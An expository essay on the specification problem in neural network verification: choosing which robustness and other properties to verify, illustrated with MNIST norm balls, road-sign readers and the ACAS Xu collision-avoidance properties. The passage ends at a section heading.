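# The Specification Problem in Neural Network Robustness: Choosing Which Properties to Verify

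## Networks, properties and proofs

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that tries to prove statements about how trained neural networks behave. Neural networks are the programs behind most modern image recognition. A person has to supply the statements to be proved. This is easy for a program that sorts a list, because the output must simply contain the same items in order. Nobody knows how to write down the full requirement for a program that recognises dogs in photographs, so people write down fragments of it, such as that a slightly brighter photograph of the same dog should still count as a dog. The *specification problem* is the difficulty of stating formally what we want from a network when we can state only part of it and must choose which part.

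### From pixels to scores

The usual small example is a network that recognises handwritten digits. MNIST, a public collection of such digits, contains greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. Each pixel is a number between 0 (black) and 1 (white), so an image is a list of 784 numbers. The classifier is a function f that takes this list and returns ten scores, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The predicted class is the digit with the largest score. If 7 scores 0.8 and the other nine digits share the remaining 0.2, the network classifies the image as a 7.

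The function f is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by constants called weights, adds up the results, and passes each sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The arithmetic is easy to follow, but the weights explain very little about what the network does. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) compare two toy networks of the same shape, each with nine weights. The first has weights of 1, 0 and −1, and a little algebra shows that it returns the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It returns 9.026 for inputs 4 and 9, and 92.79 for inputs 4 and 93. Both outputs are close to the larger input, but it is hard to say what rule the network follows. An image classifier has at least thousands of weights, and often millions.

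Those weights normally come from training. Developers collect images with their correct labels and pick a loss function, which measures how far the network's scores are from the right answer. Gradient descent then starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that lowers the average loss on the examples. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) points out that this procedure aims to get as many of the examples right as possible, but doesn't require the network's answers to stay stable when an image changes a little.

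In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a short routine for computing factorials always stops and always returns the factorial. He could do this because mathematics already had a definition of "factorial" to check the routine against. No such definition exists for "picture of a cat", and Albarghouthi calls this sort of full correctness proof unrealistic for deep learning. Bollig says that if we could write the definition down, we would probably not need the network.

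Some networks perform tasks that have a complete definition, unlike recognizing a handwritten 7. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the weights of small networks directly from plain-language specifications, with no training data. They proved that one of these networks, which checks the Luhn checksum on card numbers, is exact on all 10^16 possible inputs.

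### Stating a property

It is still possible to prove things about parts of the network's behaviour. A *property* is a precise statement that for every input meeting one condition, the network's output meets another. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) expresses this with sets: if the input x lies in a set X, then the output f(x) lies in a set Y. For example, let c be a particular image of a 7. A property of the digit classifier might be that if every pixel of x is within 0.1 of the same pixel in c, the network classifies x as a 7.

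The *precondition* is the part of the property about inputs, here that every pixel of the image is within 0.1 of the corresponding pixel of c. The *postcondition* is the part about outputs, here that 7 gets the largest score. A *counterexample* is an input that meets the precondition but violates the postcondition. For example, a faintly smudged copy of c, within 0.1 at every pixel, would be a counterexample if the network classified it as a 1. A single counterexample refutes the property.

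Albarghouthi writes a close relative of this property in a notation taken from Hoare logic, a system from 1969 for reasoning about programs:

{ |x − c| ≤ 0.1 }  r₁ ← f(x), r₂ ← f(c)  { class(r₁) = class(r₂) }

The precondition stands in the first braces and the postcondition in the last, with two runs of the network in between. The postcondition requires only that x and c receive the same class. If the network mistakes c for a 1, the formula is still true as long as the network also mistakes every nearby image for a 1. Later in the book Albarghouthi uses a version that names the correct label, which fails if the network gets c wrong, so even a one-line property involves a choice about what to verify. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), makes the general point that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable but not whether it is correct.

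Both versions are forms of *local robustness*, which means that the predicted class stays the same for every input in a *perturbation set*, a set of changed versions of one given input. The property is local because it covers only that set, so a proof for this 7 does not establish robustness for the next 7 in the collection.

The most common perturbation set is a *norm ball*, which contains all inputs within a fixed distance, the radius, of a given input. In the l-infinity ball, each pixel may change independently by up to the radius, so the precondition above describes the l-infinity ball of radius 0.1 around c. The l2 ball instead uses ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences.

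The choice of distance matters, as an example from Albarghouthi shows. If one pixel in the black background of the 7 turns white, its value goes from 0 to 1, so both distances equal 1. But the l-infinity ball of radius 1 contains every possible image, including the all-black and all-white ones, which nobody wants classified as a 7. The l2 ball of radius 1 is much smaller. It allows one pixel to change completely, or all 784 pixels to change by 1/28 each, but not both.

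Albarghouthi offers the 0.1 formula as a way of saying that brightness should not matter. The formula covers a 7 that has been uniformly brightened by at most 0.1, but it also covers an enormous number of speckled images that no uniform change in brightness would produce, so it is a much stronger requirement than insensitivity to brightness.

Local robustness concerns one image at a time. To summarise a whole network, researchers report its *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that the classification stays the same throughout the perturbation set. If a network classifies 99 of 100 digits correctly and the verifier finds a proof for 95 of those, its certified accuracy is 95%. The figure means little without the radius of the perturbation set. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis,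 Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports a certified accuracy on MNIST of 98.53% for the l-infinity ball of radius 0.1 and 93.98% for radius 0.3.

### Testing some inputs, verifying all of them

Testing runs the network on some inputs and checks the outputs, while verification proves that the postcondition holds for every input in the set. Testing cannot verify the property for the ball around c because the ball contains too many images. Even if each pixel could only stay as it is or shift by 0.1, there would be 2^784 images, a number with 237 digits, and the real ball also contains everything in between. A *verifier*, the program that attempts the proof, therefore has to reason about the whole set at once.

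Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, because robustness covers all the inputs near an example and almost none of them are in the data.

Testers can run attacks, algorithms that search the ball for a counterexample, instead of picking inputs at random. Finding a counterexample disproves the property. If an attack finds none, a better one might still succeed, and Brau and colleagues describe many past methods that seemed to make networks robust until someone improved the search.

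Attacks and proofs can give very different results for the same network, as Melis and colleagues showed. They trained one MNIST network to withstand attacks, and at radius 0.1 it withstood a strong standard set of them on 98.97% of the images. But a leading verifier failed to complete a proof for any of the first ten images within the limit of 1,000 seconds. They trained a second network of the same design with provability in mind. It withstood the attacks on 98.55% of the images, and the verifier proved it robust on 98.53%. The first network may well be just as robust as the second, since ten images are a small sample and an unfinished proof is no evidence of a fault. But the only evidence for its robustness is that some particular attacks failed.

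### Soundness and completeness

A verifier can prove that the property holds, find a counterexample, or answer "unknown". It is *sound* if it never proves a false property. If a sound verifier reports that the network classifies every image within 0.1 of c as a 7, no counterexample exists in that ball. A verifier is *complete* if it always reaches a proof or a counterexample. Soundness and completeness are independent, so a verifier that answers "unknown" to every question is sound even though it is incomplete and useless.

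Definitions of soundness and completeness vary somewhat across the literature, as *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) acknowledges. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) counts a bogus counterexample as a failure of soundness, whereas Liu and colleagues count it as a failure of completeness. Everyone agrees that a sound verifier must not issue false proofs.

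People accept incomplete verifiers mostly because they are fast. A fast method may compute, for each class, a range that contains the score at every point in the ball. Suppose, with numbers borrowed from Albarghouthi, that there are only two classes, and that the score for 1 stays between 0.1 and 0.2 while the score for 7 stays between 0.3 and 0.4. Then 7 has the higher score everywhere in the ball, which completes the proof. If the range for 7 is instead 0.15 to 0.4, the two ranges overlap. The method is fast because it computes wider ranges than necessary, so the overlap might come from a real counterexample or only from the loose estimate, and the verifier should return "unknown".

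The scoring of the field's annual competition shows how much the field cares about soundness. A task might consist of an MNIST classifier, one image, a radius and a time limit. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and nothing for answering "unknown" or running out of time. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, as many as it earns for fifteen correct ones.

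The organisers generally do not know the right answers beforehand. When two tools give contradictory answers, the tool that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. In 2026 they began requiring the counterexample to meet the precondition exactly. Earlier editions allowed a small numerical tolerance, which in effect enlarged the ball, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct.

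The tolerance was there because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while computers round at every step. *No Soundness in the Real World* warns that a proof about the idealised network may therefore not hold for the one people run.

### Having to choose

All of this assumes that somebody has written down a property. Albarghouthi's textbook illustrates the difficulty of specifying properties with a photograph of a dog. The network should still predict "dog" for any slightly brighter or darker version. We also want the prediction to survive changes in contrast, rotations, Instagram filters and changes in white balance (the correction that makes white objects look white under different lamps), "and the list goes on". Albarghouthi concludes that writing down everything we want from a network is often impossible, which forces us to pick some properties and leave out others.

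A proof about one item on that list may not cover the others. Rotating the 7 by a few degrees moves its stroke off some pixels and onto others, changing some from nearly white to nearly black. The rotated digit is therefore far outside the ball of radius 0.1, and a network proved robust within that ball might still misclassify it.

Albarghouthi also describes a network that steers aircraft away from collisions. One of its properties applies when an intruder is slow and at least 55,947 feet away, and the network's own aircraft is fast. In that case, the score for "do nothing" must stay below 1,500 (this network chooses the action with the lowest score). A computer scientist would not think of thresholds like these unaided. Cordeiro and colleagues report that the engineers who designed the collision avoidance software formulated the nine original properties. Albarghouthi writes that even with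 such an expert, we might not cover every corner case. According to the book, a number of people in the verification community, including Albarghouthi, argue that specification is harder than verification.

The book makes this remark without trying to measure it. I doubt that anyone could, since the two difficulties are of different kinds. Mathematicians can state exactly how hard verification is, and a yearly competition tracks progress on it. Specification has no similar measure of progress, and no program will report that a list of properties omits white balance. The aircraft network is also an easy case for specification, because it has only a handful of inputs and each has a physical meaning, whereas a single pixel of a photograph means almost nothing.

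In his closing chapter, Albarghouthi calls finding the properties to verify one of the hardest problems in the field and the least discussed. The problem still seemed to get little attention four years later, when *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) described verification research as largely concentrated on a few kinds of property, especially local robustness, which remains well defined where a full specification is impractical.

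Someone verifying a neural network first needs to understand why any list of properties will be incomplete, and then draw up candidates that suit the network's intended use. Each candidate needs a formula and a limit on how large an input change the network's answer must survive. These must be set before anyone can estimate how much computation the proofs will take, which determines how far the list must be shortened. A broader property can sometimes replace many narrow ones, and whatever is still missing is left to testing. Text and language models need separate treatment because sentences can't be varied in brightness the way images can. The final question is what people can justifiably believe about the network once the listed properties have been verified.

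## Why the list of desired properties cannot be completed

Albarghouthi's list of things a photo classifier should withstand ends with white balance, but it could also include fog, motion blur and scratches on the lens. Researchers have given four reasons to doubt that anyone could complete such a list. These reasons rest on different assumptions, so refuting one does not necessarily refute the others, though people often treat them as the same.

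### There is nothing to compare the network with

A complete list of properties would have to exclude every bad classifier. Suppose someone wrote such a list for deciding whether a photograph contains a cat, so that any network with all the listed properties would classify every photograph correctly. Together, the properties would fully define "contains a cat" in terms of pixels. A program could then classify photographs by applying that definition directly, and nobody would need to train a network.

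Bollig makes the same point, as do Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, who note that developers turn to machine learning because they can't state clear requirements. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, think it is hard to write a specification for the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects, and perhaps impossible to write one for tasks that resemble a Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person.

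Part of the difficulty is that the properties have to be written in terms that are themselves hard to define. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that a formal logic needs basic terms, while a camera supplies only an array of pixels. "Ear" and "whisker" would help define a cat, but they would also have to be defined in pixels, and an ear is hardly easier to define that way than a cat. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) concludes that in some cases data may be the only way to specify what a system should do. A collection of labelled photographs then replaces the definition, but it doesn't determine the right answer for any photograph outside the collection.

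The argument assumes that a definition would be practical to run, which isn't always true. For example, you can check that a list is in order without knowing a good way to sort one. This difference between checking and computing matters little for a classifier with ten possible answers, because a program that can check an answer can try all ten. A definition might also be too slow or large to use. Engineers could then train a network to imitate it, just as they trained the aircraft collision-avoidance networks to imitate a large table of rules.

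A definition could also start from the scene and work towards the image. Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, consider scene descriptions, which record what is present and where, and a rendering procedure R that turns a description s into an image R(s). They use these to define a kind of robustness in which similar scenes must lead to similar outputs. A stricter definition could require the answer "cat" on R(s) for every description s of a scene that contains a cat. This would define the task without being a classifier, since it gives no way to get from a photograph back to the scene. But it needs a renderer that matches real cameras and a formal account of everything a scene can contain, so much of the original difficulty reappears in describing scenes. Seshia and colleagues call the existing work on such descriptions very preliminary.

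A property can also use a second network as the reference. Albarghouthi formalizes the requirement that a small, fast network give the same label as an older one on every possible input. The formula is exact, but a network that satisfied it would repeat all the older network's mistakes.

### New transformations keep coming

Even without a definition of a cat, someone might try to list every change that a cat classifier should withstand. Hu and colleagues made an unusually systematic attempt to find the changes that matter for safety. They started with CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 hazards that can arise anywhere between the light source and the vision program. They removed the entries about algorithms, the number of observers and time, which no change to a single image can represent, leaving 954 entries.

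They then looked for software that could produce such changes and found 50 distinct transformations in two well-known collections, Albumentations and ImageNet-C. Hu and colleagues judged 45 of them safety-related, and 31 of those could produce a continuous range of changed images. Several transformations can correspond to the same checklist entry, so the team kept only one per entry and ended with eight: changes to the red, green and blue values, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and random noise. They chose these to demonstrate a method, not to provide a full list. Still, eight transformations are far fewer than the 954 hazards, and they do not include rotation.

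Transformations also combine. Suppose one proof covers a handwritten 7 rotated by up to five degrees and another covers the same 7 brightened by up to 0.1. A 7 that is both rotated and brightened belongs to neither perturbation set, so neither proof applies. With 50 transformations, each either used or not, there are 2^50 combinations, or about 10^15, even ignoring their order.

The situation is better than that number makes it look, because a single property can let the angle and the brightness vary together, which covers each change alone as well as both at once. In principle, one property could have 50 parameters. But many mild changes can add up to an illegible image, so whoever writes the property would need to know which combinations are still legible.

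A single rule can define an infinite list, as "divisible by two" does for the even numbers. A list of transformations would be complete if someone had a similar rule for generating its members. The obvious candidate is "every change that leaves the right answer the same", but applying this rule requires knowing the right answer for the changed image. Rotating a 6 by 180 degrees produces a 9, and the formula for rotation does not give the angle at which the image stops being a 6. The argument that transformations are open-ended therefore depends partly on the lack of a full definition. But it does show that people who never wanted a full definition, and only hoped to add one useful property after another, cannot tell when they have finished.

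The starting images for local robustness, around which a classifier's answer should stay constant, cannot all be listed either, as Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) observe in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*. Listing them would require imagining every natural image that will ever occur.

### Realistic images have no definition

One way around this would be to state one property that covers all realistic images. Albarghouthi notes that most combinations of pixels are noise, and it doesn't matter which digit a classifier assigns to them. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that specifications should cover only the inputs a network will meet in operation, which they call the *data manifold*. But they say that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of it.

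The usual substitute is the union of small regions around each training image. Depending on the training set, this union can contain from thousands to hundreds of millions of regions and still miss most of the inputs that matter. If the regions are l-infinity balls of radius 0.1, a new handwritten 7 will usually lie outside all of them, as will a training 7 shifted by one pixel.

If the input set is too wide, the verifier will find counterexamples that look like random noise, and engineers learn little from them. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry expect a similar problem with traffic. They doubt that anyone can name all the relevant variables of a city street at rush hour. Even if the variables were known, they argue, a model broad enough to include everything that might happen would produce so many spurious bug reports that verification would be useless in practice.

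Car makers describe the conditions for which they build a system in a written *operational design domain*, which might specify motorways in daylight. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) explains why such a description remains coarse. At an intersection, route-planning software needs information about lanes, traffic lights and other road users, but a network that works from camera images is also sensitive to illumination, weather, colour and texture. The possibilities at the level of pixels are practically infinite, and Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to determine every relevant property of the world. A driver can understand "motorways in daylight", but a verifier needs a definition of which arrays of pixels the phrase includes. Some researchers train a second network to describe realistic images,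 but its description can also be wrong.

Goodfellow and Papernot point out that people agree that everything inside a small enough norm ball belongs to the same class, so nobody has to decide which of the images in it are realistic. But the two researchers suspect that the true region in which the answer should stay constant is larger and less regular in shape, in which case verifying only the ball leaves part of that region unchecked.

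Realism is also the wrong criterion when someone is attacking the system, because an attacker can submit an image that no camera would take. A face scanner on a locked door can't ignore static, although an app that sorts holiday photographs can. Goodfellow and Papernot therefore treat the choice of inputs as a separate decision, and compare it to the way compilers leave their behaviour undefined for some programs.

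### What people meant and what they wrote down

The face scanner and the photo app need different lists because people use them for different things. Even two systems with the same purpose may need different lists if their sensors differ. *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (Poddey, Brade and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of metal structures by the road, which may matter to a car that uses radar. Heat radiation may be irrelevant until someone adds a sensor that responds to it.

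Following earlier work by Stellet and others, Abrecht and colleagues distinguish three kinds of behaviour. *Intended behaviour* is what people want from the system, *specified behaviour* is what they have written down, and *implemented behaviour* is what the system does. (Poddey and colleagues use "intended" for the written purpose and "aimed" for the unwritten one.) For example, a developer who wants a network to recognise dogs in family photographs might write properties about brightness and rotation. The trained network could satisfy both properties but still mistake dogs for foxes under yellow lamplight. A verifier would report success because it compares the implemented behaviour only with the specified behaviour. The fault is a gap between the specified and intended behaviour, which the verifier does not check. Poddey and colleagues warn that a vehicle can likewise operate as specified,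 pass its verification and still be unsafe.

A developer cannot complete the list just by thinking harder, because people have not yet formed some of the intentions it should record. Poddey and colleagues observe that people can often say what they expect in a particular situation once someone describes it, but nobody can identify all the situations that will matter. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which developers did not foresee and which many collections of training images lack. A network would generally classify their riders as pedestrians. Before scooters appeared, hardly anyone could have had a view on whether that was acceptable.

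People discover some omissions only after they cause harm. Poddey and colleagues divide the possible results of a development project into eleven regions, according to whether the system is acceptable, whether it behaves as its developers expect, and whether monitoring would reveal a difference. In one region, the system is unacceptable and behaves differently from what its developers expect, but monitoring doesn't reveal the difference. People then discover the fault only through an "unacceptable loss", which in traffic could mean a death. Testing before release may not prevent this. If the testers share the mistaken assumptions of the people who wrote the specification, the system can pass its tests and make everyone more confident in those assumptions.

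In the same paper, Poddey and colleagues imagine an omniscient observer who can tell whether any combination of purpose, surroundings and machine is perfectly valid. If the observer wrote down the boundary between valid and invalid combinations, only verification would remain. They add that the boundary would be too complex for anyone to manage, even if someone could determine it.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a work on software written by AI agents, calls the difference between intent and stated requirements the *requirement gap*, and attributes it to omission, ambiguity, conflict or change. All four occur with image classifiers. Someone writing a specification may forget white balance, or write "slightly brighter" without a number. Wanting rotation never to matter conflicts with wanting to tell a 6 from a 9, and the arrival of scooters changes what a street looks like.

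Unlike the other arguments, this one applies to almost any software. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry acknowledge that good formal specifications are hard to write even in fields where formal verification has succeeded. An incomplete specification has worse consequences for neural networks, because a programmer can fill the gap with common sense or ask a question, whereas training produces whatever weights fit the examples. Abrecht and colleagues note that two networks can perform equally well on the training measure and still have completely different weaknesses that are not obvious.

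### How strong the claim is

A complete list of desired properties exists in principle, but it is too long to write out. If each of the 784 pixels in a digit image takes one of 256 values, as in the common 8-bit format, there are 256^784 possible images, or about 10^1,888. Because that number is finite, a table could give the correct digit for every image or mark it as not a digit, and "the network agrees with the table" would be a complete specification. A machine that had filled in a billion billion rows every second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10^36. Someone would also have to decide how to label each ambiguous image, such as a smudge that might be a 1 or a 7.

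The requirement that a network agree with a careful human would be a complete list by itself. It is short and most people would accept it, but a verifier can't check it without a formula, and nobody has one for a careful human's decisions. Hu and colleagues base their requirements on a version of it, in which a change that doesn't affect a human's decision shouldn't affect the system's decision either.

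Hu and colleagues addressed this with experiments. They asked about 2,000 people to recognise cars in altered photographs and used the results to estimate how much of each change people tolerate. They then tested 13 trained classifiers on samples of altered images. The method is useful because it found failures that existing methods had missed. But it replaced the single requirement with separate requirements for eight transformations, and testing samples does not prove that a classifier meets them for every image.

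In practice, nobody can write a complete list of properties for a task like recognising cats that the people concerned would agree on and a verifier could check. Nobody can write out the giant table, and a verifier cannot formally check whether a network agrees with a careful human. Norm balls around the training images are easy to write and suitable for a verifier, but hardly anyone would agree that they cover everything we want. This claim could weaken, because it depends on what people can currently describe and compute. For instance, a renderer that everyone trusted would make some properties about scenes much easier to state.

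### What an incomplete specification can achieve

Software engineers have long worked with partial specifications. Bollig mentions termination and freedom from deadlock (a state in which parts of a program wait for each other forever) as natural requirements. Engineers find a proof that a sorting program always terminates useful, even though it doesn't show that the program sorts correctly.

Partial specifications can be just as natural for networks. Albarghouthi gives the example of a network that describes how objects in a picture are arranged. It should never report that A is on top of B, B on top of C, and C on top of A. In another example, a network that estimates house prices should not lower its estimate when the floor area increases. Neither property requires a definition of an object or a correct price, and proving either one rules out a whole class of errors.

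An incomplete list is no reason to dismiss verification, but a partial list may do less for an image classifier than for an ordinary program. A web browser should not crash on any input, even a meaningless one, so that requirement can be written without saying which inputs are realistic. For a classifier, most possible inputs have no right answer. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues, 2020) warns that established techniques may fail on deep learning systems for a related reason. Fuzzing, which tests a program with many unusual inputs, may assume that the program is well defined over most of its possible inputs. Robustness properties are also mostly local, so the value of a partial list depends heavily on which properties are chosen.

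Some neural networks do have complete specifications. Seshia and colleagues point to networks that sort lists or perform other defined computations, which can be fully specified in the traditional way, and a network that checks Luhn numbers has been proved to meet its specification. These examples don't help us specify a network that recognizes cats, because in each case somebody had defined the function before anyone built the network. Devanbu and colleagues expect ordinary programming to be more cost-effective for tasks that are easy to specify, so complete specifications will tend to be available where networks are least needed.

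A third reply is to specify something else. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry recommend that engineers describe the behaviour of the whole system and leave the perception network without an exact specification of its own. Their example is a car that must keep a minimum distance from other objects. Seshia and colleagues write the requirement for an automatic emergency brake, in which a network looks for obstacles in camera images and a controller acts on what it reports:

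G [ car moving ⇒ dist(car, object) > Δ ]

G means "at all times", dist is the distance between the car and an object around it, and Δ is the minimum safe distance. The formula does not refer to pixels, and writing it does not require defining what an obstacle looks like. The formula also helps separate serious errors from harmless ones. If the network misclassifies a bus as a truck but the car still brakes, the requirement holds.

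A car that stays parked satisfies the formula, so the formula does not fully specify good driving. Engineers can add requirements about speed and progress, which also involve quantities that physics already defines. Proving the formula is harder, because the proof has to account for the network's behavior. Seshia and colleagues have derived constraints on a network's inputs from a requirement on the whole system, but they say that these constraints only guide the search for counterexamples and are not a specification for the network.

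Cordeiro and colleagues describe a related difficulty, the *embedding gap*. The surrounding program works with objects in the world and the network works with lists of numbers, so someone has to specify how to translate between them. This is simple when the input is a measured distance, but a photograph requires an account of which pixels correspond to which objects.

One could try to verify a requirement on the whole system instead of on the network, such as that a self-driving car keeps a safe distance from pedestrians. The proof would probably need an assumption such as "the network reports every pedestrian within 50 metres". That assumption is itself a property of the network, and "pedestrian" still has no definition in terms of pixels. For many other classifiers, such as one that labels photos in an album, the surrounding system has no obvious requirement to verify.

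## Drawing up the candidate properties for a given use

Brightness and rotation matter to almost any image classifier, but someone verifying a particular network can find more specific properties by starting from its use. They describe the conditions in which the system is meant to work, list what varies in those conditions, list the wrong outputs that could cause harm, and write a sentence for each pairing of a variation with a harmful output. This usually produces more plain-language candidates than anyone will verify.

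### From operating conditions to sentences

The description of conditions is called the operational design domain. Abrecht and colleagues quote the definition that car makers use, which covers the environment, geography, time of day and road features. Car makers usually build the domain from scenarios, such as overtaking on a motorway in rain. For aircraft, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) proposes starting from parameters and the kinds of data the system can encounter. Parameters suit verification better than scenarios because a range of values is easier to turn into a precondition.

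In its guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) notes that the range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. For example, the domain can include snow and a temperature of 30 degrees, but not both at once. EASA also recommends including scenarios of degraded operation, in which the system is not performing as expected.

A network that reads road signs from a car's camera illustrates the second step. The light changes during the day, and rain or fog can obscure the sign. Dirt collects on the lens, and the sensor ages. The car approaches signs from different angles, and somebody may put a sticker on one. The checklist of camera hazards that Hu and colleagues filtered is a good source of further entries.

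The third step is to decide which mistakes matter. Abrecht and colleagues use a chain of causes from ISO 21448, a standard for vehicle hazards that arise even when no part is broken. A *triggering condition*, such as a type of sign missing from the training data, exposes a weakness in the network. The network then gives a wrong output, which may cause the car to do something dangerous. For example, if the network fails to detect a new kind of stop sign, the car may drive through the junction, but if it misclassifies the sign as a different one that also requires stopping, the car still stops.

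The possible harm therefore helps to determine the postcondition. Local robustness would require the network to keep naming the same sign, but safety at the junction requires only that it names some sign at which the car must stop. This weaker requirement allows harmless confusions, so a failure tells the engineers more. Some pairings for the sign reader might look like this:

| What varies | Harmful output | Candidate property |
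|---|---|---|
| Low sun | No sign reported | However much brighter or darker the picture of a stop sign becomes, up to a limit, the network reports a sign that requires stopping. |
| Viewing angle | Stop sign read as a speed limit | From every angle up to a limit, the network does not report a speed limit. |
| Dirt on the lens | No sign reported | Wherever a spot of a certain size falls on the picture, the network reports a sign that requires stopping. |
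| An attacker's sticker | Stop sign read as a speed limit | Whatever pattern fills a small patch of the sign, the network does not report a speed limit. |

These sentences have no numbers yet, so a verifier could not use them. The main reason to write them in words first is that a road engineer can then read them and object.

It helps to write beside each sentence how often the condition occurs and how bad the outcome would be, since safety engineers commonly treat risk as the product of the two. Training normally gives every example equal weight, as Abrecht and colleagues point out, so a rare but deadly case has little influence on the network unless someone deliberately gives it more weight. Even if training neglected such cases, the candidate list can include them.

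### A checklist of property types

Properties derived from conditions and harms tend to be of one kind, requiring that the network's answer stay the same when the picture changes. Seshia and colleagues classified the kinds of property that researchers had stated for neural networks by 2018, and their classification can be used as a checklist to find other kinds. The categories overlap, so it matters little which one a property is assigned to.

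*Robustness* comes first. Besides the local form there is a global one, which makes a similar demand of every pair of inputs that lie close together:

∀x₁, x₂: x₁ close to x₂ ⇒ f(x₁) ≈ f(x₂)

*Semantic invariance* groups inputs by meaning instead of closeness and requires the network to give the same answer for every input in a group. Whoever writes the property chooses the groups. For a network that detects cars, a group might contain all the pictures that differ only in the car's position or apparent size. Such pictures usually lie outside each other's norm balls.

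*Monotonicity* applies where inputs have a natural order. If one loan applicant earns more than another and everything else about them is equal, the network should not refuse the richer one and accept the poorer. Writing ≼ for "ranks no higher than", the property is:

∀x₁, x₂: x₁ ≼ x₂ ⇒ f(x₁) ≼ f(x₂)

*Fairness* has several definitions. Individual fairness requires similar outputs for similar people. Demographic parity requires, for example, that men and women have the same probability of getting a loan, which is a property of the population rather than of any one applicant. Counterfactual fairness requires that the decision would have been the same if the applicant had been of the other sex. Checking this requires a causal model, because an applicant's sex may have affected other entries on the form, such as income.

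*Input-output relations* are the general form of property, combining a precondition on the input with a postcondition on the output. They suit tasks where someone can state the right answer for a whole region of inputs.

*Distributional assumptions* are requirements on the world the network operates in. Many theoretical guarantees about machine learning hold only if the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training examples. An ageing camera sensor can break that assumption even if nothing on the road changes. Writing the assumption down makes someone responsible for checking it.

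Seshia and colleagues also list requirements on how networks with memory behave over time, criteria for how thoroughly tests exercise a network, and properties of the training algorithm. The classification also has gaps, because it includes only what researchers had already thought of. For example, it has no heading for a network's confidence, although the designer of the sign reader may well want low confidence when mud covers the lens.

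### The aircraft networks and their ten properties

The best-known list of candidate properties is for the collision-avoidance networks in Albarghouthi's example. These networks imitate a table of rules for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn. Engineers developed them because the table takes up more than two gigabytes, a concern on certified aircraft hardware. The 45 small networks together need less than three megabytes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced a verifier in *Reluplex* and tried it on these networks.

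The system uses seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they are no longer separated vertically, and the previous advice. The last two determine which of the 45 networks is used, with one network for each combination of nine time values and five possible pieces of previous advice. That network takes the other five quantities as inputs and scores five options: "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed, and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system chooses the option with the lowest score.

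Katz and colleagues wanted to rule out unnecessary turns, inconsistent advice within a region where the advice should be uniform, and strong turns when the aircraft are still far from losing vertical separation. They tested ten properties:

| | Situation | Required output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | Proved on 41 networks, unfinished on 4 |
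| 2 | Same as property 1 | "Clear of conflict" is not the worst option | Proved on 1 network, false on 35 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | "Clear of conflict" is not the best option | Proved on 42 networks |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly | "Clear of conflict" is not the best option | Proved on 42 networks |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | Proved on 1 network |
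| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear of conflict" | Proved on 1 network |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Unfinished on 1 network |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | False on 1 network |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advice weak right | Strong left | Proved on 1 network |
| 10 | Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" | Proved on 1 network |

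The false result for property 8 exposed a real fault. The property concerns an intruder behind and to the right, flying in almost the same direction. With ρ for the distance in feet, θ for the direction of the intruder and ψ for its heading relative to the aircraft's own (both in radians, counted anticlockwise), and speeds v in feet per second, the precondition is:

0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200, 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200

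The verifier found an input in this region where the network's advice was inconsistent with the original table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to remove it.

Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the networks were judged to be behaving acceptably. The property was at fault because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, so one that has just advised a turn may keep doing so even when the intruder is far away. Dropping a requirement because the network fails it is a risky habit, and it is defensible here only because someone who knew the design could give a reason.

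The system's engineers formulated the original properties, of which Cordeiro and colleagues count nine and Katz and colleagues list ten. Julian and Kochenderfer, who co-wrote *Reluplex*, had also worked on turning the table into networks. A verification researcher could have guessed that an approaching intruder calls for a turn, but would have been much less likely to propose property 9, which requires a network that has been advising a weak right turn to switch to a strong left.

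### What the ten properties leave out

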